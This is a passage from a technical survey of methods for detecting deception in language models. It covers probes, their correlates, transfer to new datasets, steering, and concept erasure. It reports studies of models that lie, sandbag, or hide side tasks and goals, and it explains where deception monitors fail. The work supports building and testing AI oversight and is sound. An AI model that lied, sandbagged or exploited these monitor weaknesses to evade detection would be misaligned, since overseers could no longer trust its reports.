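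| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (yes or no) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (yes or no) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
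| New probe, with instruction-conflicting answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The nine older probes represent eight methods, because the probe for true and false statements appears in two formats. On the compliance test, seven of the eight methods produced inverted probes, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The exception, a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. Von Klinski and colleagues regard this probe as inverted throughout, which fits its scores of 0.196 and 0.000 but not its two scores around 0.65. Either way, it ranked every answer wrongly on the persona-belief test, so it is not a reliable detector of truth.

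The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because its designers knew which correlates the tests would involve, although the tests used different tasks from the training data, such as sums in brackets. The score of 0.976 on the shared-persona test is better evidence, since the training data contained no role-play. The improvement seems to come from the instruction-conflicting answers. Adding them to the training data of the probe for chat replies, with no new topics, raised its score from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 on the shared-persona test.

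The shared-persona test puts answers into contexts where the model would not have produced them, but this alone does not explain why the "Did you lie?" probe fails. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one, the probe scored 0.991 instead of 0.328. The probe's score depends on whether truth agrees or conflicts with its correlates.

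Results on one model may not hold for another. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on compliance for Llama, but 0.989 for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. The new probe did well overall on all three models, though it was weaker on some fictional personas. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its shared-persona score was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3.

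Even a perfect score on a reversed test does not show that a probe ignores the correlate. Suppose a probe adds 1 to an answer's score for truth and 0.8 for compliance. With compliance reversed, every true answer scores 1 and every false one 0.8, so the AUROC is 1. If another kind of instruction had twice the effect on the activations, false answers would score 1.6 and rank above true ones. Testing all four combinations of truth and compliance would reveal the problem by comparing obedient and disobedient answers that are equally true.

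### Correlates missing from the list

The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 shows the risk of relying on such tests. It scored 1.000 with the original prompts and on the likelihood and persona-belief tests, and 0.990 on the compliance test, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more correlates to find.

One candidate is staying in character. In the persona-belief test, Nora can state the false belief or not without breaking character. In the shared-persona test, a flat-earther breaks character by saying that the Earth is round. If someone then asks whether the last answer was a lie, the model may judge it from the flat-earther's point of view.

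A probe can pass every test on the list and still fail, as adding a third feature to the two-feature example shows. Suppose deception adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation, violation adds (0, 2, 0), and an unlisted correlate adds (0, 0, 2). The dataset crosses deception with violation perfectly, but the unlisted correlate occurs in every deceptive text and no honest one. The class means are (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0, 2).

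Violation doesn't affect this probe's scores, so reversing violation leaves its AUROC at 1. But the probe adds 4 to a text's score for the unlisted correlate and only 1 for deception. If the correlate occurs in honest texts instead of deceptive ones, the AUROC falls to 0.

This dataset fails the theorems' diversity conditions. The condition for sparse pairs, for example, requires data in which every other changing concept, including those nobody has thought of, sometimes changes while deception stays the same. Crossing deception with compliance, likelihood and persona belief satisfies the condition for those three, but guarantees nothing about staying in character or any other correlate that still changes with deception.

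Deciding by coin toss whether the speaker lies balances the two classes on everything settled before the toss, even properties that nobody listed. The topic and the speaker's job, for example, will be about equally common in both. The toss does not balance anything that comes with the lie or with the method of producing it, such as the wording of an instruction to deceive.

Another approach is to collect data from many settings, in the hope that no unlisted correlate accompanies deception in all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues combined 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, with at most 8,000 from each. Their probes detected agents working on hidden side tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. More training data improved detection, but the data always came equally from all 28 families, so the experiment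 doesn't show whether more variety helps.

### Transfer between datasets

If a probe works on a kind of deception that was absent from its training data, any correlate it relies on must at least be present in both datasets. Probes often fail to generalize in this way, and Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when a model reported on its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

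The information needed for better transfer was already in the activations. Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which they varied most, and searched for the ones that gave the best results on each new dataset. They still trained the probe only on role-play data, but they used labels from the new dataset to choose the components. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging.

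Those labels would not be available for an unknown kind of deception, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component from the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and to judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Using the 19 components with the best ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging. The components that contributed most to the original probe did not transfer any better than the full activations.

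We would expect this if several directions fit the training data equally well. Choosing among them requires information from outside the data, which here was either labels from the new dataset or the language model's judgement about which contrasts were general. That judgement can fail too, because a correlate such as secrecy is as general as deception.

Liars' Bench tests transfer more widely. According to Al Zami and colleagues, instruction-pair probes were close to chance on most of its datasets at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary replies. They tried to do better with role-play, subtracting the average activation of honest personas from that of deceptive ones. Adding personas who falsely deny knowing things improved the ranking of lies about hazardous knowledge.

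The improvement came from the wording of the replies. Of Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the persona directions scored within the range that Al Zami and colleagues got from 1,000 random directions. This comparison is stricter than comparing with 0.5, because a random direction can score well above 0.5 on a small or unusual dataset.

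A probe with a good AUROC can also have a useless threshold. At the middle layer, the instruction-pair probe for Llama ranked the hazardous-knowledge lies well but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. Even when Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

### Whether instructed and role-played lies can replace spontaneous ones

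Nearly all of this evidence comes from lies that people instructed a model to tell or wrote for it. Such lies are easy to produce and to vary independently of their correlates. However, operators mostly care about lies that a model tells without being asked to.

Luikham compared probes trained on instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B, collecting spontaneous lies from scenarios with an incentive to deceive. The best probe trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.934 on spontaneous deception and did even better on instructed deception. Instructed examples were therefore a reasonable substitute for spontaneous ones in training a probe to tell deception from honesty in this model.

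Luikham suggests that the asymmetry arises because spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. The instructions could also explain it. A probe trained on instructed lies can learn to recognise the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous scenarios, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies cannot.

Cooney and colleagues found that probes transfer worse to models trained to lie. To look for the cause, they prompted an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, the same lie that some of the trained models tell. The instruction-pair probe was at chance even on the prompted model, so its problem was the kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained models.

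Jayabahu's results point the other way. At first, probes behaved very differently on a Llama model trained with rewards to deceive than on one instructed to deceive, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. When Jayabahu compared trained and instructed models from other families that both lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, the difference in the probe's final scores disappeared. Some apparent differences between instructed and trained lies may therefore reflect how consistently the models lie. The game is too simple to show whether this holds in longer conversations.

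If a model that speaks as a flat-earther also comes to represent the Earth as flat, its statements are closer to sincere mistakes than to lies. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether this happens, using 15 historical personas and a truth scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a persona moved the scores of falsehoods that persona would have believed by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model harmful more broadly, moved the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

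Role-played falsehoods therefore mostly contradict what the model represents as true, as lies do. The persona still has some influence. With a prompt alone, false statements that the persona would have believed scored higher than equally false statements on the same topics that it would have rejected, for all 15 personas. A probe trained on role-play could pick up this difference, and the role-play probe in the table scored only 0.640 when the persona's belief conflicted with the truth.

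*Rift* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion about transfer in general. It reports that a probe trained on Qwen also detects deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, even when the training and test data use different templates to produce the lies. However, the templates are all prompts, so the result shows that prompted lies resemble one another but does not test whether the probe detects spontaneous lies.

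The strongest evidence in favour of substitutes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. For almost all the models they probed, every training transcript came from a source other than the model itself, and most contained simple falsehoods that the context contradicts. Yet their best probes detected models' lies about hidden goals, in the same setting where Cooney and colleagues had little success. These probes used several layers and many tokens, and were trained on far more varied data, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

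Instructed and written lies are therefore sensible training data, especially because an experimenter can vary lying independently of known correlates. But a builder should not test the probe only on these lies. The test set should also include some spontaneous lies with carefully checked labels, held out from training, even if there are too few to train on.

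## Testing a found direction by changing activations

Even if a probe ranks lies correctly with the correlates reversed, the model may not use the probe's direction when it lies. To find out, experimenters change activations partway through the computation and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Steering** adds αv to the activation.
- **Ablation** removes the activation's component along v. If v has length one, this leaves h − (h·v)v.
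- **Concept erasure** transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can recover a concept's label from them.

Earlier sections treated interventions as a source of training data. Here someone has already chosen a direction and wants to test it.

A wrong direction can pass such a test. In the first example, deception adds (1, 0), violation adds (0, 2), and the difference of means in the skewed training data is (1, 1.6). Steering with this vector raises violation by 0.8 for every unit of deception, but the model should still lie more because deception rises too. Ablation is just as misleading. A lie that breaks an instruction has the activation (1, 2), and ablating the wrong direction leaves about (−0.18, 0.11), so both concepts almost disappear. A lie that breaks no instruction starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0.72, −0.45), so most of the deception remains. If 90% of the lies in the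 test break instructions, the ablation will look successful.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Their running example is refusal:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
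| Association | Do activations predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can decode refusal at this layer | Whether the model computes or represents refusal there |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Changing this activation affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
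| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have caused a refusal? | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

If adding αv to the model's activations makes refusals more common as α increases, v gives an experimenter some control over refusal. But this doesn't establish that the model has a variable for refusal with v as its direction, because v may combine several concepts or act through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The result also shows only that adding αv is sufficient to increase refusals. Other components may produce refusals without it.

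Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. Many of these claims relied on verbs such as "encodes", which only some readers will interpret as causal.

Anyone can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed, which shows what the model would have done had that activation been different. To answer a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have told the truth if it had not been inclined to deceive, we also need to know which change to the activation removes that inclination and what to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when edits to activations answer such counterfactuals.

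### Why different steering vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even perfect knowledge of a steering vector's effects would not determine the vector. Let F be the part of the network from the steered layer to the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. For small α,

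F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv,

where the Jacobian J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is a nonzero vector n with Jn = 0. Then for any number β,

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv.

To this approximation, adding v + βn to the activation therefore changes the logits by the same amount for every β. For example, if the activation has three coordinates and the logits do not depend on the third, adding (1, 0, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 5), although the two vectors are 79 degrees apart.

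Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of prompts to get a steering vector v. They then added to v a random perpendicular vector of length one and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. Over ten random vectors per trait, the scores with the altered and original steering vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Both figures are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible difference, so the altered vectors kept almost all of their effect on the trait.

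This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the added vectors barely changed v if its length was much greater than one. In a separate test, the added vectors were as long as v, and the logits did change, so these vectors do affect the model's output. The change was 85% to 105% as large as the change from the original steering with v for Qwen, and 54% to 84% as large for Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two effects was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. But the replacement is a larger change, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction. The ratios for Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, are lower and harder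 to explain by length alone.

They also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar scores. If only the component along v affected sentiment, the second vector should have shifted it the opposite way. Either the perpendicular component also affected sentiment or neither vector had much effect.

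Their estimate of how many directions the model ignores has a similar problem. It counts directions in which activations hardly vary across 200 prompts, but changes along those directions may still affect the output. With one activation per prompt, the 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as ignored, whatever the model did with them.

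### How far the argument reaches

The derivation is correct, but it makes the strong assumption that the model ignores some directions completely. This assumption fails if J has full rank, which is possible because there are far more tokens than activation dimensions. At the last layer, the diversity condition from the section on next-token training guarantees that J has full rank (if we leave out the final normalisation step). Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on J having a low effective rank, which means that many directions have a small influence rather than none.

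J also depends on the prompt, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on the output for any prompt. The proof does not show that any such direction exists. Strong steering can also move the activation outside the region where the linear approximation holds. And because equivalence is defined only by the output, someone who also records later layers might be able to tell the vectors apart.

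Even where the argument holds, steering may still be able to separate deception from violation. If violation affects the output, adding some of it to the steering vector changes the output, so the blend and the pure deception direction have different effects. A difference that never affects the model's output has no practical consequences for steering.

The choice of what to measure creates a much larger ambiguity. Suppose the experimenter records only a deception score for each output. Near a given activation with 4,096 dimensions, a single smooth score changes along one direction and stays roughly constant along the 4,095 perpendicular to it. In the two-concept example, steering along (1, 0) and (1, 1.6) would produce the same deception score at every strength if the score did not depend on violation. Measuring violation as well would distinguish the two directions.

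### Steering when a correlate reverses

Likelihood is one of the correlates that von Klinski and colleagues reversed when testing probes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on steering in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They averaged the activation differences between correct and wrong answers to get a vector that should favour correct ones, then added it to Gemma-3-4B's activations on questions about social bias and safety. When the model already gave the correct answer more probability, the vector increased that answer's log-probability more than the wrong one's, but when the wrong answer was initially more probable, the vector favoured the wrong answer.

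Yu and colleagues conclude that such directions track how much probability the model gives an answer, rather than concepts such as correctness. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer as the positive example. On a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

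This is good evidence that the vector does not represent correctness as a person would judge it. It is less clear that the vector represents only likelihood. A model that gives a wrong answer more probability may also believe that answer, in which case a direction representing the model's beliefs would reverse in the same way. To separate belief from likelihood, we would need questions where the model assigns high probability to an answer it believes is false, as when a prompt rewards wrong answers.

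### Looking for concept features inside steering vectors

If a steering vector represents a concept, decomposing the vector with an SAE that has a feature for that concept should reveal the feature. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and CryptoBench, a collection of computer security concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Shukla decomposed each steering vector into SAE features and checked whether the concept's own feature was among the top 20.

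This happened for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about 4 in 950, and the rate was not significantly better than chance in any of the 20 combinations of method and layer. Vectors computed directly from activations resembled some SAE features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, but they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

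One explanation is that the steering vectors work without representing their concepts. Another is that the SAE did not recover the concepts, which can happen even when it meets its training objective. For example, absorption could split a concept among many narrow features, none of which would match a vector for the whole concept. A steering vector is also a difference between activations, so it may remove one concept while adding another, whereas most SAEs are trained on whole activations and do not allow negative feature values.

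The test would be easier to interpret with a positive control. For example, one could construct a model with a known concept direction, steer along it, and check whether the SAE finds the right feature. If it doesn't, we can learn little about real steering vectors from its failure on them. One could also steer with the SAE's own feature for each concept. If that has no effect on the concept while the steering vector does, the failure is more likely due to the feature than to the steering vector.

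The overlap with formatting and syntax features is some evidence that the vectors computed from activations captured surface correlates. For the gradient-trained vectors, the results do not support one explanation over the other. For both kinds of vector, an effect on behaviour and a match with a labelled feature are separate pieces of evidence.

### Why erasing a correlate can remove part of the target

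Erasing one of two correlated concepts from the activations also changes the other. This complicates using erasure to rule out a correlate, as when we remove violation and then test whether the deception probe still works.

In the 90% example, half the texts are deceptive. Texts with a violation have the mean activation (0.9, 2), and texts without one have (0.1, 0). To stop every linear classifier from detecting violation, an eraser has to make these means equal, so it must remove their difference, (0.8, 2). Only one coordinate is left:

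d − 0.8v.

Obedient truths score 0 on this coordinate, and disobedient lies, the most common kind of lie, score 0.2. The gap between them was 1 on the original deception coordinate, so even a little noise could now make most lies look like obedient truths. The score also still depends on violation. Obedient lies score 1 and disobedient lies 0.2, so anyone who knows that a text is a lie can tell from its score whether it broke an instruction.

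An older approach, iterative null-space projection, trains a probe for the unwanted concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that this can damage the representation of the target concept, because the probe may also rely on that concept's features. They tested the method on classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradiction and negation words were correlated in the data, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

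Amnesic probing treats a drop in performance after a concept is erased as evidence that the model relied on that concept. Here it would have given the wrong answer. Stopping the projection early did not reliably fix this, because in a synthetic task the classifier began to depend on the unwanted concept before its performance collapsed.

Later methods avoid repeated projection, but the conflict remains. LEACE, for instance, equalises the two means while changing the activations as little as possible. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no linear eraser can do everything we might want when the concepts are correlated. Suppose a linear score for deception has mean m₁ for lies and m₀ for truths, and violation makes no difference to the mean within either group. In the 90% example, the average score of texts with a violation then exceeds that of texts without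 one by

(0.9 − 0.1)(m₁ − m₀).

Erasing violation across the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ = m₀ and the score no longer separates lies from truths on average. In the example, erasing violation separately among lies and among truths instead removes (0, 2) and leaves d intact, but violation is still predictable from deception because the two are correlated.

He and colleagues used chest X-rays to measure how much erasing a correlate impairs detection of the target. The target was a collapsed lung, and the correlate was the chest tube used to treat it. A collapsed lung was present in about 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube from the embeddings across the whole dataset lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasing it within each diagnosis lowered the AUROC only to 0.865. After either procedure,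 a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of about 0.77, because neither method protects against nonlinear classifiers. The experiment used image embeddings, but the proof applies to any activations.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the target's label. The paper also proves that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation after erasure makes the same predictions as it would with LEACE, because both methods remove the same direction. The eraser can help when the rest of the model stays frozen, as in tests of a language model. But in the 90% example, the activations' covariance with the deception label points along (1, 1.6), so the eraser would preserve a blend of deception and violation.

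To test a deception direction, it is therefore better to erase violation separately within lies and within truths, or to balance the data first. A drop in the probe's performance after ordinary erasure is not enough to show that the probe relied on violation.

### Four checks, in order

1. **Does the direction affect the target?** Steer both ways, and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same length. If nothing happens, the model may not use the direction, but the method may also be at fault. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until small changes in the choice of tokens and layers made it possible. A probe's weights can also fail as a steering vector because the two directions may differ.

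2. **Does it leave each correlate alone?** Measure violation, likelihood and the other known correlates in the same outputs. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that steering one behaviour can strongly change others. A side effect may mean that the direction is a blend. It may also mean that deception itself causes the correlate, for example if a model that has lied goes on to break a rule to protect the lie. Steering only the sentence that contains the lie, and checking whether the correlate changes immediately or only later, can help to tell these apart.

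3. **Do different datasets and seeds give the same answer?** Disagreement between seeds suggests that the data or the training method does not determine the direction. Agreement between seeds shows only run-to-run stability, so the datasets should differ in their correlates. If they disagree, at least one direction may be a blend, or the model may represent the concept differently in different settings. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors that drove performance on the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. It is worth comparing the vectors' effects as well as their angles, since a difference in angle may lie in directions that the model mostly ignores.

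4. **Can we predict its effects in new settings?** Write down the expected direction and size of each effect before running the test, and include settings where the correlates reverse. If the effect on deception reverses too, as the effect on correctness did for Yu and colleagues, the direction probably depends on a correlate. If the effect only varies in size, the linear approximation may have failed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes some of this unpredictability to activation differences that combine several overlapping concepts and therefore act differently on different inputs.

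A direction that fails the second check can still be useful for steering if its side effects are acceptable. Failing the fourth check is more serious for anyone who plans to use the direction on untested prompts.

### Whether a useful direction needs to be identified

Some researchers would judge a direction only by whether it is useful. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would bring researchers closer to their real goal. On this view, if a direction catches lies or makes a model more honest, it does not matter whether it corresponds to a true latent variable. The view has much in its favour, since nobody can fully verify the assumptions of an identifiability theorem on real text.

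Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is an identifiability requirement. They cite steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs and SAE probes that fail when the data change. An identifiability theorem would show which assumption to check, though it would not prevent such failures.

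How much this matters depends on how the direction is used. A company that filters one kind of customer message, and regularly checks the results against fresh labels, can rely on a direction that blends the concept with its correlates for as long as the correlation lasts. Someone monitoring a model for deception can't easily do the same. The lies that matter most may be rare, hard to label and unlike those in the tests, so a reversed correlation could go unnoticed. A pragmatist could accept this, choose proxy tasks in which the correlations reverse, and use the theorems to decide which reversals to include.
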